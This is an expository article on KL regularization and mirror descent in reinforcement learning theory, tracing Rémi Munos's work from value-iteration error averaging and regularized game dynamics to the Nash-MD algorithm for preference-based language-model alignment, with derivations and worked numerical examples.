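# Rémi Munos on KL Regularization and Mirror Descent: From Reinforcement Learning Theory to Language Model Alignment

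## What are KL regularization and mirror descent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many of its algorithms limit how far the program's behaviour can move during training. They often measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL regularization subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Mirror descent, a method from optimization theory, improves a solution in steps, and each step trades off a gain against the distance from the previous solution. If the solution is a probability distribution and the distance is the KL divergence, a mirror descent step and a KL-regularized update are the same calculation.

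Rémi Munos is a reinforcement learning theorist who has used that calculation in two rather different settings. He was at DeepMind for the 2020 paper on the first and at Google DeepMind in Paris for the 2024 paper on the second; a paper of his from 2025 lists Meta's research laboratory FAIR and New York University as its authors' affiliations. ML Anthology's *Munos, Remi*, a bibliography, lists 173 publications. A handful of them, all with co-authors, bear on the subject:

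- Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, analyse what a KL penalty does in reinforcement learning.
- Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, use regularization to find equilibria of games.
- Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training language models on human preferences by solving a game. They first posted the paper in 2023.
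- Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation*, and Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, develop related algorithms.
- Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study training on responses that another policy generated.

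The KL penalty in the 2020 paper measures distance from the previous policy, while the 2024 paper adds a penalty for distance from a fixed policy. Researchers call both "KL regularization", so it is easy to apply a result about one to the other without noticing.

### Policies, values and divergences

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. After each action, the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The action value q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and following π afterwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The notation ⟨π, q⟩ denotes the average of q under the policy, Σ π(a|s) q(s,a).

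For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. No future rewards follow the response, so there is nothing to discount and q is just the reward. Theorists call this one-step case a contextual bandit, and Munos and colleagues use it as the setting for their theory.

The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios:

KL(π, π') = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π'(a))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. A policy that always picks the first of two actions has a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from a coin flip. The coin flip has an infinite divergence from that policy, because half the time it picks an action that the policy never picks. The algorithms below put the policy being trained first. Dropping a response therefore adds fairly little to the divergence, but giving any probability to a response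 that has zero probability under the comparison policy makes the divergence infinite.

### The mirror descent step

Without any penalty, the policy that maximizes ⟨π, q⟩ puts all its probability on the action with the highest q, however narrow the lead and however poor the estimate. Mirror descent moderates the jump:

πₖ₊₁ = the π that maximizes ⟨π, q⟩ − λ KL(π, πₖ)

Here πₖ is the current policy and λ > 0 is the weight of the previous-policy penalty. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) credits the method to Nemirovsky and Yudin (1983). In general, the method can use any distance from a family called the Bregman divergences. With squared Euclidean distance, the step is an ordinary gradient step, at least when no constraint restricts it.

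With KL, the maximizer has a closed form, and a little algebra is enough to find it. Define a candidate policy p(a) = πₖ(a) exp(q(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives q(a) = λ log p(a) − λ log πₖ(a) + λ log Z. Put this into the objective and the terms in πₖ cancel:

⟨π, q⟩ − λ KL(π, πₖ) = λ log Z − λ KL(π, p)

The choice of π does not affect the first term on the right. The second is never positive and reaches zero only at π = p. So the new policy is p:

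πₖ₊₁ ∝ πₖ exp(q/λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the normalization left out. Each step multiplies the old probabilities by exponentials of the values, and 1/λ acts as the step size, usually written η. Over many steps the q estimates add up in the exponent, and Vieillard and colleagues' averaging theorem starts from this sum.

### Adding a reference policy

Now add a second cost, with weight τ, for distance from a fixed reference policy μ. The objective becomes

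⟨π, q⟩ − λ KL(π, πₖ) − τ KL(π, μ)

The two penalties look like separate forces on the policy, but they collapse into one. Both contain the term Σ π log π, and the rest is linear in π. Collecting terms, their sum equals (λ+τ) KL(π, m) plus a constant, where m ∝ πₖ^α μ^(1−α) and α = λ/(λ+τ). The policy m is a geometric mixture: its log-probabilities are a weighted average of those of πₖ and μ, up to normalization. A single KL penalty toward m is the problem already solved above, so the combined update is

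πₖ₊₁ ∝ πₖ^α μ^(1−α) exp(q/(λ+τ))

The memory weight α is the fraction of the old log-policy kept at each step. It equals 1 when τ = 0, which gives the plain mirror descent step, and 0 when λ = 0, which removes the old log-policy from the update.

An entropy bonus is a special case of KL regularization. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π log π, measures how spread out a policy is, and reinforcement learning algorithms often reward it to keep a policy from settling too early. If μ is uniform over N actions, KL(π, μ) = log N − H(π), so penalizing divergence from the uniform policy is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) also treats entropy-regularized learning as a special case of KL-regularized learning. Vieillard and colleagues analyse the combination of an entropy bonus and a KL penalty for moving away from the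 previous policy. Their framework covers Trust Region Policy Optimization, which stays near the last policy, and Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards entropy.

Notation varies between papers. Vieillard and colleagues write β for the memory weight α, whereas Munos and colleagues use β for the weight on μ in a geometric mixture. Munos and colleagues also describe their updates by a step size η = 1/(λ+τ) rather than by λ, which makes α equal to 1 − ητ. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy has weight 1/η, so η there corresponds to 1/τ. That paper also treats problems with several steps, where the value of an action has to include the penalties that the policy will incur later.

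### An example with two responses

Suppose a model can give two responses, A and B, and A's reward is higher by 0.3. The model starts at 50/50. The convenient quantity is the log-odds of A, log(π(A)/π(B)), which is 0 at the start. Taking the difference of the combined update's logarithms for A and B gives

new log-odds = α × (old log-odds) + (1−α) × (log-odds under μ) + 0.3/(λ+τ)

With λ = 0.7 and τ = 0, each step adds 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 to the log-odds, which grow without bound. With λ = 0.7, τ = 0.3 and a uniform μ, each step keeps 70% of the old log-odds and adds 0.3. In the last column of the table, λ rises to 2.7 and τ stays at 0.3.

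| Step | λ = 0.7, τ = 0 | λ = 0.7, τ = 0.3 | λ = 2.7, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 1 | 0.43 (60.6%) | 0.3 (57.4%) | 0.1 (52.5%) |
| 2 | 0.86 (70.2%) | 0.51 (62.5%) | 0.19 (54.7%) |
| 3 | 1.29 (78.3%) | 0.657 (65.9%) | 0.271 (56.7%) |
| 10 | 4.29 (98.6%) | 0.972 (72.5%) | 0.651 (65.7%) |
| Limit | no bound (100%) | 1 (73.1%) | 1 (73.1%) |

*Log-odds of response A, with its share of the probability in brackets.*

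The previous-policy penalty sets the pace and the reference-policy penalty sets the destination. Rearranging the update makes the reason visible:

change in log-odds = [0.3 − τ × (log-odds − log-odds under μ)] / (λ+τ)

The bracket contains a constant push from the reward and a pull back toward μ that grows with the gap. Movement stops when the two balance, at a gap of 0.3/τ. λ appears only in the denominator, so it can slow the approach but cannot shift the balance point, whereas τ affects both. *Rate or Fate?*, a 2026 paper on learning from noisy rewards, has the same pull in continuous time. It sorts all responses into good and bad, and its KL term moves the log-odds between the two groups back toward the reference in proportion to their distance from it. The two-response example therefore carries over, at least in part, to problems with many responses.

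Once the policy stops changing, it equals its predecessor, so the previous-policy penalty is zero. The reference penalty remains positive as long as the policy differs from μ. In the example, always answering A would raise the expected reward by 0.15 over the coin flip, but the reference penalty would be 0.3 × log 2 ≈ 0.21, so the reward minus the penalty would be lower than without training.

The distortion can be large if μ favors the lower-reward response. If the reference policy gives A only 20%, the log-odds under μ are −1.39 and the resting point is −0.39, so A ends with 40.5% and the lower-reward response remains more likely. Whether this is a defect depends on how far one trusts the reward. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* treats the shift as a drawback of entropy regularization, which "alters the learning objective" and keeps the algorithm from the optimal action. Vieillard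 and colleagues quote a bound: an entropy bonus of weight τ lowers the value by at most τ log N/(1−γ). For the two responses (where γ does not apply), the bound is 0.21 and the actual loss is 0.08.

Some methods fall in between. *EMA Policy Gradient*, by Zhang and Ba, replaces the fixed reference policy of language model training with a moving average of the model's own past versions. In the two-response example, the policy can then settle only when it puts all its probability on one response, because the average keeps following the policy and the penalty never becomes strong enough to balance the reward. The method is therefore closer to penalizing distance from the previous policy, except that the average also includes much older versions.

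### Human feedback and the tilted reference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides a reward when nobody can write one down. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work on preference-based learning that two groups published independently in 2011. For a language model, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and training adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model.

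The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns one score r(x,y) to each response and turns differences in score into probabilities:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))))

The left side is the probability that a random person prefers y to y'. If y scores 0.3 higher than y', this probability is 57.4%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

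The policy then maximizes expected reward minus τ KL(π, μ), averaged over prompts, with μ usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses). Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the learned preferences may be more accurate on responses like those from μ, and developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. The optimum is the combined update with λ = 0 and q equal to the reward:

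π(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ)

This is the reference policy, tilted toward high reward. Mirror descent with the same τ and any λ > 0 approaches the same policy, but more slowly. In the example, τ = 0.3 turned a 57.4% human preference for A into a 73.1% share. Setting τ = 1 would have reproduced the human split, and a τ below 0.3 would exaggerate it further.

The choice of μ matters far more for a language model than for two responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A uniform reference would put almost all its weight on these, and no reasonable reward could outvote them. The same number rules out computing the normalizer directly. One way around it is to compare two responses to the same prompt, since the normalizer then cancels:

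r(x,y) − r(x,y') = τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) − τ log(π(y'|x)/μ(y'|x))

Arnal and colleagues point to a group of methods that enforce this kind of consistency condition on data from any source. One of them is Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Preferences as a game

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score, which ranks all responses in a single order, but a population's preferences may not fit any single order. Munos and colleagues construct a population of three equally common types of people in which y₂ beats y₁, y₃ beats y₂, and y₁ beats y₃, each two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

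This is more natural to model as a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers that player's response. The payoffs always sum to one, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the three-response case, both players choose each response with equal probability at equilibrium, and each wins half the time. An opponent could exploit any unequal mixture. Nash-MD, the algorithm from the 2024 paper, looks for the equilibrium of such a game with the reference-policy penalty applied to both players.

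## Why does staying close to the previous policy help reinforcement learning?

In the two-response example, the previous-policy penalty only made the policy change more slowly. But that example used the true rewards, and reinforcement learning algorithms rarely have the true action values. They estimate them from samples, often with a neural network, and build each new estimate on the previous one. The argument for the penalty is based on how it affects the errors in these estimates.

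Several algorithms used the penalty, or something equivalent to it, before there was a good account of why it worked. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2012), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, kept a table of action preferences and added each round of value information to the old preferences instead of overwriting them. Munos co-wrote the papers on two others, Speedy Q-learning (2011) and Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation, or MPO (2018). Speedy Q-learning averages successive value estimates, and Kozuno, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, describe it as a special case of KL-penalized value iteration. MPO reweights the current policy's actions by exponentials of their values and then trains a network to imitate the result.

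Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, all later co-authors of *Leverage the Average*, gave such methods a common framework in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2019). A Markov decision process is a formal description of a problem with states, actions and rewards. The framework covers a family of convex penalties and makes the link to mirror descent explicit. In the first version of *Leverage the Average*, posted in March 2020, Vieillard and colleagues wrote that theorists still understood little about why the KL penalty helps.

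### A policy that remembers every estimate

Value iteration repeats two steps: pick the best policy for the current value estimate, then compute a new estimate from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Vieillard and colleagues put the KL penalty into both steps:

πₖ₊₁ = the π that maximizes ⟨π, qₖ⟩ − λ KL(π, πₖ)

qₖ₊₁ = r + γP(⟨πₖ₊₁, qₖ⟩ − λ KL(πₖ₊₁, πₖ)) + εₖ₊₁

Here P averages over possible next states, and ε stands for whatever goes wrong in the estimate, such as too few samples or a network that fits poorly. The first line is the mirror descent step, so πₖ₊₁ ∝ πₖ exp(qₖ/λ). The same formula applies to πₖ, and so on back to a uniform π₀:

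πₖ₊₁ ∝ exp((q₀ + q₁ + … + qₖ)/λ)

The KL-regularized policy depends on the sum of all the value estimates so far, weighted equally, whereas an ordinary greedy policy depends only on the latest one. If one estimate puts an action's value too high and another puts it too low, the errors cancel in the sum. Equivalently, the policy is a softmax (exponentials rescaled to sum to one) of the average estimate, with a temperature λ/(k+1) that falls as learning goes on.

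λ sets that temperature but has no effect on the weights in the average. Even as λ approaches zero and the policy simply picks the action with the highest average, all the old estimates still count. So the protection comes from memory more than from small steps.

The penalty in the second line also matters, because it makes the updates easy to add up. By the closed form, the bracket in that line equals Wₖ − Wₖ₋₁, where Wₖ = λ log Σ exp((q₀ + … + qₖ)/λ) is a smoothed maximum of the summed estimates. Summed over iterations, these differences telescope, which leaves only the last W and a constant. Dividing by k gives an equation for the average estimate h:

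h ≈ r + γP max h + (ε₁ + … + εₖ)/k

up to terms that shrink like 1/k. Without the last term this is the Bellman equation, which only the optimal values solve. A value function that misses the equation by δ lies within δ/(1−γ) of the optimal values, and within δ/(1−γ) of the true values of the policy that acts greedily on it. That policy therefore loses at most 2δ/(1−γ).

Ordinary value iteration has no equation like this for its latest estimate. It computes each estimate from the previous one, and new errors keep the two from becoming equal. Errors of size δ can push the estimates δ/(1−γ) away from the optimal values, and a policy that acts on those estimates can fall short of the optimal return by about 2/(1−γ) times that distance.

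### The two bounds in numbers

Vieillard and colleagues prove that after k iterations the penalized scheme loses at most

2/(1−γ) × ‖average error‖ + 4v/((1−γ)k)

compared with the optimal policy. The double bars mean the largest absolute entry over all states and actions, and v = (largest reward + λ log N)/(1−γ) bounds the values. For ordinary approximate value iteration, the standard bound is

2γ/(1−γ)² × (discounted average of ‖error‖) + 2γᵏv/(1−γ)

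Positive and negative errors can cancel in the first bound because it averages the errors before measuring their size, but not in the second, which measures the size of each error first. Previous analyses had achieved either the averaging or the linear dependence on 1/(1−γ), and this analysis was the first to combine them.

Take γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1, errors of size 0.1 and a very small λ, so that v is about 100.

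| | No penalty | Previous-policy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the errors | 19,800 | 200 |
| Error term, errors all alike | 1,980 | 20 |
| Error term, independent errors, after 10,000 iterations | 1,980 | about 0.2 |
| Starting-point term after 1,000 iterations | 0.9 | 40 |
| Starting-point term after 10,000 iterations | almost 0 | 4 |
| Starting-point term after 40,000 iterations | almost 0 | 1 |

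*Bounds on the loss in value. The 0.2 is for a typical state and action; the maximum over many would be somewhat larger.*

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so a bound of 1,980 guarantees nothing. These are worst-case upper bounds, so they don't show that ordinary value iteration actually performs that badly, or how the two algorithms compare. But the penalty slows convergence. The starting-point term takes about 40,000 iterations to fall below 1 with the penalty and about 1,000 without it.

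The independent-errors row applies only when errors average out to zero. If a network overrates the same action at every iteration, averaging does not remove the error, although the factor of 200 still applies. Rare, very large errors also cause problems. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, injected an error of up to 100 at every hundredth iteration while solving small mazes. With a small λ the policy kept oscillating, and with a large λ it converged but slowly. The theorem cannot explain this difference, because its error term does not contain λ. Their method raises λ when the latest error is large, which gives that estimate less weight in the sum.

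### Adding an entropy bonus

Many algorithms also add an entropy bonus with weight τ. This lowers the memory weight α below 1, so older estimates count less. The policy is then a softmax of a multiple of qₖ + αqₖ₋₁ + α²qₖ₋₂ + …, and the errors are combined in a moving average with the same weights.

A moving average never includes enough errors to cancel them completely. With α = 0.99 and independent errors of size 0.1, it keeps fluctuating at about 0.007. The bound also depends quadratically on the horizon again. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for a closely related scheme that multiplies this moving average by 2/(1−γ)², or 20,000 at γ = 0.99. The error term is then about 140, again more than any policy could lose.

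In return, the effect of the starting point decays geometrically instead of as 1/k, though the entropy bonus still biases the solution. With entropy alone, α is zero and the moving average contains only the latest error. Vieillard and colleagues' analysis shows no benefit in this case.

Davey and colleagues show that evaluation errors also average out in policy iteration, which the 2020 paper had left open, and that a KL penalty in the policy update alone is enough to produce this effect. They point to two analyses of policy iteration with both regularizers, from 2022 and 2023, that seem to contradict the benefit of KL because evaluation errors do the least harm when the KL weight is zero. At least the 2023 analysis tracks only a uniform worst-case size for the errors, so it cannot account for errors that cancel. Davey and colleagues account for cancellation by keeping the sign of each error.

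### Experiments, reviews and the exact greedy step

Vieillard and colleagues ran experiments on random tabular problems and on two tasks with neural networks, the pole-balancing problem Cartpole (10 random seeds) and the Atari game Asterix (3 seeds). For the neural network tasks, they modified DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a deep network, and tried many settings of λ and τ. The KL penalty helped, and it helped more when it was also included in the value update. Entropy worked better with KL than alone. KL alone was sometimes sufficient, plausibly because a policy that starts uniform and can't move far explores a lot early on and less later, even without an explicit entropy bonus. The best amount of regularization depended on the problem.

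The NeurIPS reviewers liked the theory in Vieillard and colleagues' paper, but one called the small number of domains its most obvious weakness and wanted to see the continuous control tasks for which Soft Actor-Critic was designed. Vieillard and colleagues replied that the appendix had more experiments. The meta-review called the paper the highest-rated in its batch and recommended an oral presentation. Still, the reviewer was right that the deep-learning evidence was limited, since three seeds on one Atari game are weak support for general advice.

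A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes an exact greedy step. This step is easy when the q estimates are stored in a table, because they can be added up. With neural networks, computing the exact policy requires every past network, so most algorithms train a second network to approximate it, and the theorem doesn't cover that network's errors. Another reviewer observed that with only a few actions, one can compute the penalized policy exactly from the action values, and that this would show which approximation causes which effect.

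*Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by three of the six authors (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, without Munos), avoids the problem by training the network on q̃ₖ = qₖ + λ log πₖ instead of qₖ. Since πₖ exp(qₖ/λ) = exp(q̃ₖ/λ), the next policy is a softmax of a single network's output, which contains the whole history. In code, this means adding the scaled log-probability of the chosen action to the reward in an entropy-regularized DQN. The greedy step becomes exact again, and any fitting error moves into the value estimate, where the theorem covers it.

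StaQ instead stores the last M networks and computes the policy from their weighted sum. Davey and colleagues tested it on five simplified Atari games (the MinAtar suite) with 20 seeds per game. They compared M = 1, which has no KL penalty, with larger values up to 1,000, which was enough to keep every network. Performance rose almost steadily with M, and from M = 300 on it was almost indistinguishable from that of the exact update. On one game, raising M from 1 to 300 increased training time only from 9.6 to 10.5 hours.

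This is close to the experiment the reviewer requested. It is better evidence for the averaging account than the original deep-learning tests because the policy step adds no error of its own. Davey and colleagues also observed errors cancelling in small environments where they could compute the true values. The method needs a finite set of actions, and its memory use could become a problem on full-scale Atari.

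### How many samples does it take?

*Leverage the Average* takes the errors as given and offers no way to keep them small. Kozuno and colleagues, again including Munos, showed how to do this when a simulator can draw a next state for any state and action. In this setting, a learner needs at least on the order of H³XA/ε² draws to find a policy within ε of optimal, where X and A are the numbers of states and actions and H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. They proved that value iteration with KL and entropy regularization reaches this minimum, up to logarithmic factors, if ε is small enough. This makes the method minimax-optimal, meaning that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems. The number of draws plain Q-learning needs grows with H⁴ rather than H³, and earlier model-free methods had removed the extra factor of H only with more elaborate variance reduction.

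In one version of the proof, α = 1 − (1−γ)², which is 0.9999 for γ = 0.99. The algorithm runs for about H² iterations and draws about H/ε² next states per state–action pair in each, for a total of about H³/ε² per pair. With a larger α, it averages over more iterations and so tolerates noisier estimates. Entropy regularization speeds up convergence, which leaves more samples for each iteration. To avoid the bias, Kozuno and colleagues let λ and τ go to zero while keeping α fixed.

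The guarantee for the final policy holds only for ε up to 1/H, which is 0.01 in this example. At that accuracy, the formula gives about 10¹⁰ draws per state–action pair, ignoring constant factors. Kozuno and colleagues could not tell whether the narrow range of ε comes from their proof or from the algorithm.

### A second benefit, from curvature

Since then, theorists have found a different statistical benefit, which comes from including the reference-policy penalty, with weight τ, in the objective. With this penalty, the number of samples needed can grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The reduction is large at high accuracy, because making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples instead of a hundred times as many.

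The one-step case shows why. The algebra behind the mirror descent step also shows that any policy π falls short of the regularized optimum π* by exactly τ KL(π, π*). Now suppose the learner's reward estimates are off by f(a). Its policy will be proportional to π* exp(f/τ), and for small errors the shortfall is about

Var(f)/(2τ)

with the variance taken over actions drawn from π*. The loss is quadratic in the error, as it is near the top of any smooth hill. Sampling errors shrink like 1/√n, so the loss shrinks like 1/n.

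In the two-response example with τ = 0.3, a learner that estimates A's lead as 0.4 when it is really 0.3 loses about 0.0029. Halving the error, with an estimate of 0.35, cuts the loss to about 0.0008, roughly a quarter. Without the penalty, the learner picks whichever response looks better. In the worst case, it picks the wrong one and the true gap is about as large as the error, so halving the error only halves the loss.

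No averaging over iterations is involved, which is especially clear in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026), because its estimator has no previous-policy penalty. The estimator samples every state–action pair equally often, builds a model of the environment and solves the regularized problem in that model. With K pairs, it needs about KH³/(ε max(ε, τ)) samples, and Liu proves a matching lower bound over most of the range. When ε is larger than τ, this is the familiar 1/ε² rate. When ε is smaller, curvature improves the rate to 1/ε. The best earlier guarantee of a 1/ε rate had H⁵ in place of H³.

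In Liu's simulations with horizon H = 40, the loss fell like 1/√N up to about H³/τ² samples per pair and like 1/N after that. At τ = 1, the change comes at roughly 64,000 samples per pair, so with a long horizon, a modest number of samples can be too few to reach the faster 1/N rate.

A similar result holds when the learner gathers data as it goes. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* shows that the learner's total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes, provided that the chosen class of functions can represent the true values and the one-step updates.

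*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves a 1/ε rate for Q-learning from a fixed dataset. The guarantee for its simplest algorithm contains the factor exp(H(H+1)/τ), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for H = 10 steps and τ = 1. Pessimism, or lowering the value estimates of actions that the data barely cover, removes this exponential factor and keeps the 1/ε rate.

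All of these fast rates measure the shortfall from the regularized optimum. Liu calculates that using the penalty to approach the unregularized optimum instead requires τ to be about ε/(H log A) when the reference policy is uniform over A actions. Because τ is then smaller than ε, the problem returns to the slow regime and the rate is again KH³/ε², consistent with Kozuno and colleagues. The penalty's curvature therefore gives a faster rate only when the goal is the regularized optimum itself.

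## How did the reference policy become part of Nash-MD?

With a fixed reward, the reference-policy penalty changes which policy is optimal and can reduce the number of samples needed to learn it. In a game, it can also keep two learners from cycling through strategies as each responds to the other. Munos worked on this cycling problem in games such as poker and Stratego, and the citations in the Nash learning paper lead back to that work rather than to *Leverage the Average*.

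### Learners that go in circles

When two players learn rock-paper-scissors by mirror descent with no reference policy, their current policies never settle at the equilibrium, which is to play each move one third of the time. If one player chooses rock a little too often, the other shifts toward paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first, and so on. Only their average play over time approaches the equilibrium.

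Perolat and colleagues studied a continuous-time version of this process in a paper first posted in February 2020, a month before *Leverage the Average* appeared. With entropy as the regularizer, each player adds up all past payoffs and plays a softmax of the sum, the same form of policy as in *Leverage the Average*. Errors in the sum cancel out when the reward is fixed, but in a game, much of the sum comes from playing against strategies that opponents have since changed. Perolat and colleagues proved that if the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the policies repeatedly return close to their starting point, which extended an earlier result for one-shot games to games with many moves and hidden information.

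Perolat and colleagues fixed this by changing the payoffs. Playing action a lowers a player's payoff by τ log(π(a)/μ(a)), where μ is a fixed policy, and raises the opponent's by the same amount. The game remains zero-sum, and the current policies now approach the equilibrium of the changed game exponentially fast. To recover an equilibrium of the original game, they solve the changed game, make the solution the new μ, and repeat. They proved that this converges if every equilibrium of the original game gives all actions positive probability. Resetting μ turns the reference-policy penalty into a penalty for moving away from the previous solution, which removes the bias.

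In their tests with neural networks on Leduc poker, a small poker variant, two players using the best policies found could gain a combined 0.10 by switching to best responses. The best earlier result in their comparison was 0.12. Training sometimes diverged when τ was low. With resetting, training could still converge when τ was kept very high.

DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, used the same idea on a much larger scale. Stratego players cannot see each other's pieces, and the game tree is too large for the search methods that had worked in chess and Go. DeepMind (2022) calls the program's algorithm Regularised Nash Dynamics. DeepNash reached the top three of the all-time rankings on Gravon, an online platform where it played human experts. Munos worked on DeepNash with Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot, who later co-wrote the Nash learning paper with him.

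In *Fast Computation of Nash Equilibria in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), Munos, Perolat and colleagues tried a different way to stop the circling. Each player takes a mirror descent step against an improved version of the opponent, such as the opponent's best response, instead of the opponent's current policy. The current policies then converge to the set of equilibria, exponentially fast under some conditions.

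Munos and colleagues cite all three of these papers and take a lemma for their convergence proof from the last. They cite *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* for the regularized policy gradient that they use with neural networks. They don't cite *Leverage the Average*, even though Munos and Matthieu Geist co-wrote both it and the Nash-MD paper, and the two papers share an update, as the algebra below shows. The earlier paper may still have influenced the later one through these shared authors.

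### Why an equilibrium?

A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues also argue that an equilibrium reflects a divided population better. They return to the three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle, and reduce one type's share from one third to 31.3%. The equilibrium then chooses two of the responses 34.3% of the time each and the third 31.3%, while a policy that maximizes the Bradley–Terry score always chooses the highest-scoring response. If the same type is instead slightly more common than the others, this policy switches entirely to a different response, while the equilibrium barely changes.

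The reward maximizer in this example has no KL penalty, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The fitted scores of the three responses differ by only about 0.02 to 0.04. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.3, a penalized reward maximizer would give them probabilities of roughly 36%, 31% and 33%, so its policy would also be diverse and change smoothly. The example is a good argument against maximizing a reward without a penalty, but developers don't usually train language models that way.

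Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to remain usable as the policy changes, whereas a reward model would need retraining. Their reason is that when no set of scores fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses people happened to compare, while the probability that a random person prefers y to y' does not. They add that with limited data, a preference model will still be less accurate on responses it has rarely seen.

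This inaccuracy is one of their two reasons for keeping a reference policy in the game, along with safety. The regularized preference is

Pτ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

Here P(π ≻ π') is π's payoff in the game without penalties. Each player pays for its distance from μ and gains from the opponent's distance, exactly as in Perolat and colleagues' changed payoffs. The regularized game has a single equilibrium π\*, which both players use, and it satisfies

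π\*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π\*)/τ)

This is the tilted reference policy of RLHF, except that a response's reward is now its chance of beating π\* itself.

The penalty again changes the target policy. π\* wins or ties against every policy in the regularized game, so in the original game a single response y can beat it with probability at most 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)). With τ = 0.04, a response that has 1% probability under μ could beat π\* up to 68% of the time.

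### The same update, with a moving opponent

Nash-MD first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

mₜ ∝ πₜ^(1−ητ) μ^(ητ)

It then takes a mirror descent step from mₜ, with mₜ also as the opponent:

πₜ₊₁ ∝ mₜ exp(η P(y ≻ mₜ))

With η = 1/(λ+τ), the exponent 1 − ητ is the memory weight α, and the update becomes

πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ^α μ^(1−α) exp(P(y ≻ mₜ)/(λ+τ))

This is the combined update for a previous-policy and a reference-policy penalty, with the preference P(y ≻ mₜ) in place of q(y).

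Despite the match, the 2020 guarantees do not apply to Nash-MD. The averaging theorem limits how errors build up from one value estimate to the next, but the preference game has no Bellman recursion or horizon. Munos and colleagues also assume exact preferences, so there is no error term to average.

Nash-MD does average something, though. Munos and colleagues' theorem uses the step size η = 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t. This corresponds to λ = τt/2, so the previous-policy penalty starts at zero and grows steadily. Unrolling the update with these step sizes (a short calculation that is not in the paper) gives, after T steps,

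π_T ∝ μ exp((w₀ P(y ≻ m₀) + … + w_(T−1) P(y ≻ m_(T−1)))/τ)

with weights wₜ = 2(t+1)/(T(T+1)), which sum to one and favour recent steps. The current policy is therefore the best penalized reply to a weighted mixture of all past opponents. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, also has each player respond to the opponent's past policies, but it has to store them or their mixture. Here the log-probabilities of the current policy already contain the average. Independent noise in the preferences would plausibly average out as well, but Munos and colleagues prove nothing of the kind, and a preference model that consistently overrates a response would do so at every step.

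### The convergence proof

The proof tracks KL(π\*, πₜ), the divergence of the current policy from the regularized equilibrium, and rests on two lemmas. The first concerns the mixture. For any policy π,

KL(π, mₜ) ≤ (1−ητ) KL(π, πₜ) + ητ KL(π, μ) − ητ KL(mₜ, μ)

Because mₜ is a geometric mixture, KL(π, mₜ) equals the first two terms on the right plus the logarithm of the mixture's normalizing constant. Jensen's inequality bounds that logarithm by the last term.

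The second lemma, from *Fast Computation of Nash Equilibria*, concerns the mirror descent step:

KL(π, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π, mₜ) + η[P(mₜ ≻ mₜ) − P(π ≻ mₜ)] + 2η²

The step moves toward any policy that beats mₜ, apart from a possible overshoot of 2η². The overshoot term is this simple because preferences lie between 0 and 1.

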